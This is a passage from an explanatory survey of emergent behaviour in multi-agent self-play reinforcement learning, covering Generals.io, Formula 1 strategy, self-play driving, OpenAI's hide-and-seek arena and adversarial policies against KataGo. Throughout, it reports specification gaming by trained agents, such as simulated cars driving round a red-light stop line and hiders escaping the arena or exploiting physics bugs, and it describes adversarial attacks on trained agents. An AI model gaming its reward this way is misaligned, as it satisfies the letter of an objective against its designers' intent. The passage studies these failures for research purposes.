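A purer test of rewarding only the result used Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for territory or army size. The agent trained only against the current version of itself. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

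The agent still needed help at the start, because an untrained player almost never finds the enemy base. Instead of adding a reward, Straka and colleagues shortened the game by placing the two bases only two to six cells apart, then increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 cells. The agent moved up a stage when it won at least 60 per cent of its test games against a player that moved at random. This solves the same problem that Bansal and colleagues solved with a dense reward, but without rewarding particular moves.

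An earlier Generals.io agent by two of the same researchers learned from human games and used extra rewards, but reached only the top 25. The newer agent did better with a sparse reward, but the reward may not explain the difference, because the newer agent also trained in a much faster simulator.

*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to make a race team's decisions: how much fuel and battery energy to use on each lap, when to change tyres, and which tyres to fit. It rejected a reward based only on winning. The paper's stated reasons are that such a reward made training unstable, came too rarely, and encouraged agents to concentrate on getting in each other's way. It gives no measurements of these effects.

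Their reward instead combined the agent's lead over the opponent in seconds on each lap, which was negative if it trailed, with a fixed bonus at the end for winning. The agent also started from a policy that had already learned to minimise its race time when racing alone. Training against opponents changed only an added network that corrected this policy's decisions.

One of the resulting agents used the undercut, a standard Formula 1 tactic in which the car behind changes tyres first and gains time while the car ahead is still on worn ones. In a simulated race in Bahrain, the agent stayed about 1.6 seconds behind its opponent, just far enough to avoid the disturbed air that slows a following car. It used less fuel than its rival, stopped on lap 19, and was in front after the rival stopped on lap 22. It won by 12.82 seconds. The reward has no term for pit stops, so the tactic is emergent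 even though the reward is fairly dense.

In their drone study, Pasumarti and colleagues present blocking as a sign of sophisticated play, whereas Fieni and colleagues changed the reward in their Formula 1 study to discourage interference between agents. A reward for victory alone may well produce more varied behaviour, including some that the designer does not want.

### Driving without a winner

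Ordinary driving has no winner, and every driver wants to arrive without crashing. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of one network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at a time. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres and learned without any examples of human driving.

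Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe the same reward as nine individually tuned terms, and tested a much sparser one. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The three rewards were as follows:

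| What the reward covers | Gigaflow | Tartu | Cornelisse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | Reward | Reward | +1 |
| Collision | Penalty, larger at speed | Penalty, larger at speed | −1 |
| Leaving the road | Penalty | Penalty, larger at speed | −1 |
| Harsh acceleration | Penalty, also for sudden changes in it | Penalty | None |
| Position and direction in the lane | Reward or penalty | Reward or penalty | None |
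| Moving forward | Reward | Reward above 2.5 metres per second | None |
| Reversing | Penalty | None | None |
| Crossing the line at a red light | Penalty | Penalty | None |
| Each step that passes | Small penalty, except when stationary | None | None |

In the first two systems, most of the weights varied at random from driver to driver, and each driver could observe its own. A single network therefore produced traffic with both cautious and reckless drivers.

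The Gigaflow reward covers keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights, so these behaviours are not emergent. It has no terms for letting cars merge one at a time, making multi-point turns to avoid a blockage, or choosing another route when an obstruction appears 156 metres ahead, but the agents learned to do all three. In one test, a blocked highway forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion, every car got through.

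In a long simulation, the trained drivers averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. All the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy, each set to prioritise safety. The policy also set records on three driving benchmarks with other kinds of traffic, though self-play may not be necessary for such scores. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy trained without self-play that scored 93.1 on one of these benchmarks, against 93.8 for Gigaflow, using a thousandth as many samples. The two took a similar amount of computation in total, because Gigaflow produces samples much faster.

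The Tartu system shows more clearly which habits come from the reward and which need something else. On one set of routes it scored 29 points out of 100 to Gigaflow's 93, but its network was a tenth the size and it trained on a different map. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations, and in about 16 per cent of them the car drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, so this was specification gaming, which means earning the reward as written in a way its designers did not intend.

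Sisask and colleagues then tested traffic rules that the reward left out. Cars that started in the wrong lane for their turn moved to the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes. In another 63 scenes, a car on a main road was on course to collide with one on a side road that had a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, contrary to the rule. Hiding the line from the agents changed which car gave way in only one scene.

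To avoid a collision, one of the two cars must give way, but it doesn't matter which. Self-play can therefore produce a convention that works among copies of the same agent but fails with people who follow a different one. To measure this effect, Cornelisse and colleagues tested agents trained with their sparse reward in scenes where the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving. The agents caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of these scenes. They reached their destinations but sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps where a human driver would wait.

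Cornelisse and colleagues addressed this by adding human examples instead of more reward terms. They first trained a separate policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play agent for departing from it. The collisions the agent caused fell to 0.7 per cent, but it left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6. The recorded vehicles also could not react to the agent the way real drivers would. Still, a small amount of imitation taught the agent conventions that a reward for winning or arriving safely could not determine.

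### Competition as a source of skills

Comparing a game with a reward for variety is another way to judge what the game contributes. Some methods teach an agent several skills by rewarding it whenever another network can identify the skill it is using from its movements. An agent can satisfy such a reward with small, pointless differences in posture. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined this reward with competition in four games: wrestling and fencing for ants, air hockey for robot arms, and boxing for humanoids.

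Their agents had two levels. An upper policy chose one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a lower policy turned the chosen skill into movement. The upper policy received the game reward and a bonus for using a range of skills. The lower policy received the game reward plus

λ · log q(skill | body state)

where q is the probability that the recognising network assigns to the correct skill, and λ sets how much this counts. The recognising network could observe only the agent's own body, so an agent could not make its skills distinguishable through what the opponent was doing.

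The boxers learned to walk, punch and raise their arms in guard. Some useful movements appeared only when a boxer switched between skills. Switching from one particular skill to another made the boxer lean back from a punch, and switching the other way produced a strong forward punch. Rho and colleagues had a language model describe videos of each skill, then measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. For the ant and the humanoid, the descriptions differed about twice as much as those for skills learned by the best method without a game.

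Here too, different seeds produced different sets of skills, but movement and striking appeared repeatedly because an agent could hardly win without them. The game also limits what agents are likely to learn. As Rho and colleagues point out, boxing is unlikely to teach a humanoid to handle small objects. Because the reward combined winning with variety, the results do not show that rewarding winning alone would have produced such a clear set of skills.

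### Winning without general skill

Agents that train only to win can still overfit to their opponents. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained against a single fixed opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained with self-play. They can also fail against a weak opponent. When Pasumarti and colleagues raced their best policy against a dense-reward drone that flew poorly in the real world, all three races ended in draws because both drones crashed, although the better policy had a clear lead in two of them when it crashed.

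Gleave, Dennis and colleagues deliberately looked for such failures in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They froze the trained agents that Bansal and colleagues had released, then trained new opponents against them with a sparse reward for winning. Training the opponents took less than 3 per cent as many steps as training the original agents. In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker learned to fall to the ground and lie in an odd posture instead of blocking, and the runner usually fell over as well.

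The blocker's posture worked by affecting what the runner observed. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did much better against this blocker, though worse against a normal one. The attack was less successful against ants, whose bodies have fewer moving parts to observe. Further training against the strange blocker protected the runner from it, but training with the same method then produced another opponent that could beat the retrained runner.

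A sparse reward for winning produces complicated skills only when the opponent makes them necessary. Of all the agents in these wrestling experiments, the adversarial blocker had the reward based most purely on winning, and it learned to lie on the floor.

The weakness can persist in much stronger agents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play. Their attacking programs eventually won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat an early version of the attacker. The most effective attack lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts could learn this attack and use it without a computer's help.

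An equilibrium policy would have no such weakness, so KataGo was still far from one in this part of the game, despite its strength against ordinary opponents. Its developers added positions from the attack to its training, but attackers that trained further still found ways to win. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones.

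## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from one reward

The simulated wrestlers and racing drones learned partly from bonuses and penalties that their designers added to a reward for winning. In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, the reward depended only on who could see whom, apart from one penalty. With this reward, the two teams went through six strategies, most of them responses to what the other team had just learned.

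The experiment dates from 2019, and agents have since learned much harder games, but it is still the best-documented case of emergent behaviour from competition. Baker and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, reported both what they had expected the agents to do and what the agents did. They also repeated the training with changes to the arena, the algorithm and the amount of data, so readers can estimate how much of the result came from the designers' choices.

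### The arena and the reward

The game takes place in a square arena inside a physics simulator, a program that calculates how solid objects move and collide. Each team has one to three agents with round bodies. The arena contains ramps, fixed walls, and boxes of different sizes, some elongated. The layout changes between episodes.

An agent moves by applying a force to its own body. It can grab the nearest object in front of it, which then moves with the agent until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. Each agent receives a list of the objects and other agents in its view, with numbers such as position and velocity, rather than camera images. The list omits anything behind the agent or behind a wall.

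An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, or 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. At each of the other 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 otherwise, and every seeker receives the opposite. A hider can earn at most 144 points per episode before discounting. Straying too far outside the play area carries a 10-point penalty, which is as much as a hider loses if its team is in view for five steps instead of hidden.

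All hiders share one reward, so a hider gains nothing by shutting itself in a fort while a seeker can see its teammate outside. The trained hiders cooperated, often fetching one box each for the fort and sometimes passing a ramp from one to another to finish in time.

### The six stages

Baker and colleagues followed the agents' progress through statistics such as how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the hiders locked. The strategies appeared in this order:

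| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
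| Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes in place before building the fort | About 458 million |

The figure for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, an article based on interviews with the researchers. The other figures are from Baker and colleagues.

The seekers needed 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps against forts, but the hiders needed only 10 million to learn to counter the ramps. This is likely in part because using a ramp takes a long chain of actions. A seeker must grab the ramp, bring it to the right wall, climb it and jump, and it gains nothing until the end. The seekers had to complete the whole chain by accident before training could reinforce it. The hiders could already drag and lock objects, and only had to do the same with ramps.

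The seekers learned to use the ramps even when they were locked at the edge. They pushed a box up to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped across onto the box, which was too tall to climb from the floor. They then grabbed the box beneath them and rode it to the fort, where they could look over the walls.

Surfing is possible because the simulator's movement action applies a force to the agent's body whether or not the body is touching the floor. When an agent grabs the box it is standing on, the two are attached, so the force moves both. A person could not travel this way. To go forward, someone standing on a box has to push backwards against it, and if they are also holding on to the box, the forces between person and box cancel out. The simulator moves the agent without applying an opposite force to the box.

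The sequence also depended on the arena. Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) describes a simpler progression in which the hiders blocked the doors of a room with boxes, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then pulled the ramp into the room. In more complex arenas, the hiders built forts from long boxes. The seekers could reach a ramp left at the edge of the arena but not one inside the hiders' room, so the hiders' choice of defence may have helped decide whether surfing was possible later.

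### What the researchers expected

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, and the first strategy to surprise them was the fifth, box surfing. OpenAI, where they worked, says in its own account of the experiment that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

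The researchers published these expectations after the experiment, so they are recollections. Still, there is little reason to doubt researchers who admit they were wrong. They were also unusually well placed to predict the agents' behaviour, because they had built the arena, chosen the actions and written the reward.

About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing, more than twice as many as in all the training up to ramp defence. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers suspected no more strategies would emerge. With the same reward, arena and algorithm, they would have reported only four strategies if they had stopped at 300 million episodes. A long period without new behaviour was poor evidence that the agents had reached an equilibrium.

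### Flaws the researchers removed

Box surfing was one of several behaviours that relied on quirks of the simulated world, and the researchers did not treat them all alike. Bowen Baker told Synced that hiders tried to leave the game area until the team introduced a penalty for doing so. The ten-point term in the otherwise simple reward is therefore a correction for an emergent behaviour that the designers did not want.

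Hiders also found that a ramp pushed against the walls at a corner would pass through them and disappear. This stops seekers from using the ramp and earns hiders the same reward as locking it. Yi Wu, another of the researchers, told Synced that the team watched the trained agents to find such problems and then tried to fix the physics. According to a list of odd behaviours that the technology site Packt Hub took from OpenAI's account, seekers also exploited the physics, launching themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

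Running out of the arena is a clear case of specification gaming, because the hiders earned the reward as written without playing the intended game. Surfing is harder to classify. The seekers did find the hiders, which their reward was meant to encourage, but they did it by exploiting an unrealistic feature of the simulator. If the researchers had allowed agents to push themselves along only while touching the floor, surfing would not have worked, and the hiders would have had no reason to learn a defence against it.

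The six strategies thus partly reflect the researchers' choices. Training produced more than six behaviours, and the researchers discouraged some and kept others. They had sensible reasons, since it is hard to study how agents use ramps if the ramps can vanish from the arena. But they saw what the agents did before deciding which behaviours counted as ingenious strategies and which as bugs.

### Protecting food

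Baker and colleagues also tried other games in the same kind of arena, including one in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build large forts over the food. Instead, the hiders went up to the seekers while the seekers could not move, pushed them into a corner and walled them in.

Either solution satisfies the objective, because food is equally safe whether the walls enclose the food or everyone who might eat it. Enclosing the seekers was probably easier, because a corner already provides two walls and a few seekers pushed together take up less room than food spread around an arena. This solution relied on the preparation phase, which was meant to give the hiders a head start by keeping the seekers still. The designers had evidently not thought of a seeker as another object the hiders could move.

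Boxing in the seekers should also work in ordinary hide-and-seek, since a wall of boxes blocks the view from either side, but it is not among the six strategies. Perhaps shelters were easier to discover by accident, because a hider that happens to stand behind a box benefits at once, while a seeker with boxes on three sides can still walk out of the fourth. The agents learned one good way of earning the reward and apparently missed another that should work just as well in theory.

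### What the designers supplied

The designers did not write a reward for building forts, but they chose to put boxes in the arena, let agents lock them, and give the hiders 96 steps alone with the boxes before the chase.

The lock is the most important of these decisions. Without it, a seeker could open a fort by dragging a box away. Hiders can use the preparation phase to lock every object they reach in place, and the seekers cannot undo this. A real builder has to get weight, friction or fastenings right to keep a shelter standing, but a hider can fix an object perfectly with one action. Baker and colleagues found that agents could need far more training when each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. Changing the minimum number of long boxes had a similar effect, presumably because a long box closes a gap that would otherwise take several small ones.

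The number of stages also depended on how varied the arena was. In the full experiment, features such as the number of agents and the layout of the rooms changed at random between episodes. As Baker and colleagues removed this variation piece by piece, the number of stages fell from six to two. In some of the less varied arenas, the hiders learned the simpler strategy of running away while carrying a box as a moving shield.

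Alongside the policy, the algorithm trains a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Subtracting this prediction from the reward actually received gives the advantage used in each update. The hide-and-seek critic received the full state of the arena, including information the agents lacked, such as what was behind walls. It took no part in the game and was needed only for training.

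An invented case shows why this helps. A hider is in a closed room and cannot see outside. In half of such situations a seeker is about to climb in and the hiders will lose 40 points over the rest of the episode. In the other half no seeker is near and they will gain 60. The hider now does something useful that adds 5 points in either case:

| | Seeker about to climb in | No seeker near |
|---|---|---|
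| Points the hiders actually get | −35 | 65 |
| Prediction by a critic with the hider's view | 10 | 10 |
| Advantage | −45 | 55 |
| Prediction by a critic with the full view | −40 | 60 |
| Advantage | 5 | 5 |

Both critics are right on average, since −45 and 55 also average 5. But with the limited critic, the useful action looks very bad half the time and very good the other half, so the algorithm needs many more examples to learn that it is slightly good. When Baker and colleagues gave the critic only what the agent could observe, the agents never got past the third stage, in which the seekers use ramps.

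The amount of experience used for each update had an equally large effect. With the default batch size of 64,000, agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. The main account gives 110 million episodes, so the timings of the stages are only approximate. A batch size of 32,000 took about as many episodes but more time. Baker and colleagues write that runs with batch sizes of 16,000 and 8,000 did not converge, while OpenAI says more cautiously that they did not reach ramp defence in the number of episodes allowed. Reaching surf defence in the most complicated arena took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs, according to Synced.

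A laboratory with less computing power could easily have run the same game, seen forts and perhaps ramps, and concluded that the reward could produce nothing more. Some other choices mattered less. For example, all the agents in the reported experiments shared one network's parameters, but agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, though more slowly.

The boxes, ramps and lock determine which strategies are possible, and the critic, batch size and random layouts determine which of those the agents learn. Describing the result as six strategies from one simple reward leaves out these other design choices, which are not simple.

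### Comparison with curiosity

Competition is not the only way to get agents to do things without rewarding those things directly. Another is intrinsic motivation, often called curiosity, in which an agent earns a reward for encountering something new. Baker and colleagues tested a version that counts how often the agent has been in each state of the world. A common formula for the reward is

bonus = 1 / √N(s)

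where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the agent keeps looking for states it has seldom visited.

The agent's behaviour then depends on what counts as a state. In one version, the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, so the agent could earn a bonus only by moving boxes to new places. In another, the state included everything that a hide-and-seek agent observes. The curious agents moved objects with no apparent purpose, and the more the state included, the fewer seemingly meaningful interactions they had with objects.

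This is unsurprising because boxes can be arranged in so many ways. If the floor has 100 squares, one box can be in 100 places, but six boxes can be arranged in about a trillion ways. Nearly every shove then produces a new arrangement, and the agent gets as much reward for a random heap as for a closed shelter. If the state also includes the agent's own position and speed, the agent can reach new states just by moving around, without touching a box. With an opponent, most of these differences don't matter, because a hider's reward changes only if the arrangement affects what the seekers can see.

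Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may scale better than curiosity as environments become more complex, and that it leads to skills more relevant to humans. The first claim has some support, at least against the form of curiosity they tested. The second is weaker than it sounds, because humans find shelters meaningful and also chose a game in which shelters are useful. A curious agent had no reason to prefer a shelter to a heap. The comparison therefore shows that agents' behaviour looks more purposeful when they have a task, and a suitable single-agent task would probably have the same effect.

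### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Reward is a poor measure of progress when both sides keep changing. Ratings based on games against earlier versions can show that an agent has become stronger, but OpenAI points out that they do not show whether it has learned a new skill or improved an old one. Measuring how far boxes move is no better as a general method, since it does not show where they went.

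Baker and colleagues therefore trained hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with some that had first trained with the curiosity reward and others that started from scratch. If hide-and-seek had taught general skills, its agents should have learned the new tasks faster or done better in the end.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Agents trained in hide-and-seek |
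|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained with curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
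| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked places | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

In the counting test, unlike in the others, the researchers froze the trained network and trained only a small added layer to read the answer from the network's memory. The test checked whether the agent kept track of objects it could no longer see, as one would expect a good seeker to do.

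The result for shelter construction is the most telling. These agents had built shelters in a very large number of games, in a similar world with the same actions, but they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never moved a box.

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to separate and reuse them. They suggest that the three modest gains came from a general ability to interpret the arena, such as recognising where boxes and walls are, rather than from reusing skills like building. Another explanation is that a policy trained for a long time has strong habits and tries fewer new things than an untrained one. In that case, the agents may have the knowledge, but it is hard to bring out with this kind of training. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the agents could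 not readily use what they knew for a new purpose.

### Is it tool use?

The original paper's title describes the behaviour as "tool use". This is a fair description of what the agents do in the arena. A seeker fetches an object it has no other reason to touch, takes it to a particular place and uses it to get over an obstacle. Danny Lange, a vice president of AI at the game software company Unity Technologies who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that it was an impressive use of a tool, and wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder.

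Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, went too far when he argued that the agents had taught themselves to make their own tools. Agents can move an object or fix it in place, but they cannot change its shape or join it permanently to another. A fort is at most an arrangement of ready-made parts, and the ramps were supplied as ramps. To invent a ladder, the agents would need an arena without ladders and materials to build one from.

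People who say that an animal uses tools often also mean that it understands something about the object, for instance that a stick which reaches one piece of food will reach another. The five tests give little evidence that the agents had this kind of understanding. Mordatch said that the behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was not clear the agents' knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were very far from anything the researchers would consider intelligent.

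Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods in the work and asked whether the result was surprising after self-play had succeeded in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. He is right about the methods, since OpenAI says it used the same algorithms and training system as for its Dota 2 program. The hide-and-seek work added a game simple enough for anyone to check which behaviours the reward specified.

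Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work is meant to imitate evolution, which adapts a creature to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems. A spider can build good webs but nothing else. An agent that has built forts in millions of games, yet learns to put a shelter around a cylinder no faster than an untrained agent, is more like the spider.

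## Why one objective fits many behaviours

The hiders would have earned as many points by walling in the seekers as by building a fort. When the objective scores two policies equally, something other than the objective must determine which one the agents learn.

### Ties that the reward cannot break

Matching pennies is a small enough game to show this exactly. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a point if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. At equilibrium each player shows heads half the time, and the game is worth 0 to both. In an invented variant, the matcher can show heads with either hand, and the choice of hand doesn't affect the score:

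| Matcher | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, left hand | +1 | −1 |
| Heads, right hand | +1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +1 |

The matcher still has to show tails half the time, but it can divide the other half between its hands in any proportion. It therefore has infinitely many optimal policies, all with a value of 0.

Training has no reason to favour any of them. For a policy with one adjustable number per action, a policy-gradient update changes each number on average by

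step size × probability of the action × advantage of the action

The two hands always have the same advantage, so if the matcher starts with the left hand at 40 per cent and the right at 10 per cent, each update changes the left-hand number four times as much as the right-hand one. The left hand pulls further ahead while the opponent shows too many heads, and the right hand catches up while the opponent shows too many tails. The final split depends on where the network started and how the opponent happened to play.

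The split between hands starts to matter if the rules change. Suppose that heads with the right hand now always loses. Against an opponent that still shows heads half the time, a matcher that always used its left hand for heads still averages 0, one that used both hands equally averages −0.25, and one that always used its right hand averages −0.5. If the opponent then learns to show heads every time, the right-handed matcher loses every game. All three scored the same under the old rules, so a test of playing strength could not have distinguished them.

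Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a tie in trained networks. Their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a small maze. A digital image stores yellow as red plus green, so an agent can find the line through its red content, its green content or both, and all three methods work in training. They trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, changing only the random seed, then tested them in mazes with one red line and one green line. The agents split about evenly between the two colours, and many had no strong preference.

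Another 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in the red, green and blue channels alike. Only one both navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Some results may therefore appear only once in 500 runs of the same experiment, and experiments with competing agents seldom include nearly that many runs. The two wrestling styles that Bansal and colleagues saw in different runs may also have been equally good, or one may have been better.

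Machine learning researchers call this situation underspecification, meaning that the training data do not single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that networks with equal training scores can work in quite different ways internally, and therefore behave differently in new situations. They also describe a mathematical result in which learning can favour a solution that is slightly worse but simpler. For a simple solution 1 and a more accurate solution 2, the log-odds in favour of the simple one are approximately

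(λ₂ − λ₁) · log n − (L₁ − L₂) · n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error on each, and λ measures how complex the solution is. With an invented gap of 5 in complexity and 0.01 in error, the simple solution is more probable until n reaches roughly 4,200. The result is for Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning, and not for the reinforcement learning that produced the agents described so far. It does give a reason to expect that training may settle on a crude rule before it finds the correct one, or instead of finding it.

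### The same reward in different circumstances

Ties explain why agents may differ when everything except chance is the same. Agents with the same reward function also differ for more ordinary reasons. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied these reasons in two small games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. A hit doesn't change either agent's score. Some agents still learned to shoot, because an action's advantage includes all the reward that follows it, and an agent can collect apples without competition while its rival is gone. Agents in hide-and-seek learned to use ramps and build forts for the same reason, since these actions led to later reward.

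After 40 million steps, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly or a hit kept a rival away for longer. Where apples grew back very fast, an agent could not collect them all even when alone, so it gained nothing by removing a rival. In that setting, even the agents that gave the most weight to later rewards did not learn to attack.

The reward function was the same throughout the apple experiment, but strictly speaking the objective was not, because the expected return depends on how fast apples grow. The experiment shows that the reward function alone does not determine behaviour. Matching pennies gives a stronger result, since behaviour there is still not determined when the arena and the opponent are also fixed.

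Network size also affected behaviour. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are close to it. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In each game, the larger network learned the harder skill. If they are right, larger networks do not make agents more aggressive or more cooperative in general.

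Cooperating wolves also hunted in two ways. Sometimes they found each other first and then went after the prey together. Other times one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. The reward depends only on which wolves are nearby when the prey is caught, so it has no term for either method.

A game may also have several equilibria, and then agents can settle into different habits even though each is responding as well as possible to the other. The textbook case is the Stag Hunt, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues found inside Wolfpack when they tabulated the results of trained policies playing each other. These are one hunter's points:

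| Hunter | Partner hunts the stag | Partner goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts the stag | 4 | 0 |
| Goes alone | 3 | 1 |

If both hunt the stag, neither gains by being the only one to switch, and the same is true if both go alone. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting it earns 4p on average and going alone earns 3p + (1 − p), so the stag is the better choice only if p is above one half. Two learners that each start out hunting the stag slightly more than half the time tend to end with 4 points each, while two that start slightly below half tend to end with 1 each.

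In a two-player zero-sum game, a player has the same expected score in every equilibrium, so the choice among equilibria affects only the style of play. The choice can also affect the score in games between teammates, or between drivers deciding who gives way.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

The map also fails in the other direction. Apart from rescaling every reward, there is a much less obvious change that leaves the best policies as they were. It comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding a dense reward to the original one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping is safe if it has this form:

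R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and R is the original reward. The function Φ, called the potential, gives each state a number, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

Over an episode, almost everything cancels, because each step takes away what the previous step added. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for an episode of T steps:

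shaped return = original return + γᵀ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first state does not depend on the policy. The term for the last state disappears if the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, or if every final state has a potential of zero. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), violating this second condition loses the guarantee. When the term disappears, every policy's return changes by the same constant, so the policies keep the same ranking.

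An invented task shows how much the subtraction matters. An agent must go from a start to a halfway point and then to a goal worth 10 points, with γ = 0.9. The potentials are 2 at the start, 5 at the halfway point and 0 at the goal. In the last column, the shaping is replaced with a plain bonus of 2.5 points for each arrival at the halfway point.

| Route | Original return | With potential-based shaping | With a plain bonus |
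|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.00 | 7.00 | 11.50 |
| Back to the start once, then to the goal | 7.29 | 5.29 | 11.82 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0.00 | −2.00 | 13.16 |

Potential-based shaping subtracts 2 points, the potential of the start, from every route, so their order stays the same. The plain bonus reverses the order, so the best policy is never to finish. Under the shaped reward, a step to the halfway point also adds 2.5, but the step back subtracts 3.2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop may increase the reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

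Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works or what other rewards it contains cannot rely on any other kind of step-by-step bonus to preserve the best policies, apart from simple rescaling. The bonus for standing upright in the wrestling experiments was not the kind that preserves them, because a wrestler kept collecting it without any later deduction.

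In a game, potential-based reward shaping shifts an agent's return by the same constant whatever the other agents do, so it does not change the equilibria. An observer could watch perfect play forever and still not be able to tell which potential, if any, the designer had used.

Real training stops short of perfect play, so the added rewards affect which agent it produces. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of each action's value. The choice of potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down. Two rewards with the same best policies can still produce different agents after the same amount of training, particularly if several policies tie for best.

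### Three gaps between reward and behaviour

People often describe any unplanned behaviour as a case of the agent "doing what it was told, not what was meant". That covers only one of three things that can happen:

| | Reward earned | Whether the designer wanted it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed behaviour that serves the objective as intended | High | Yes | Hiders build a fort |
| Specification gaming | High | No | A car drives round the stop line at a red light |
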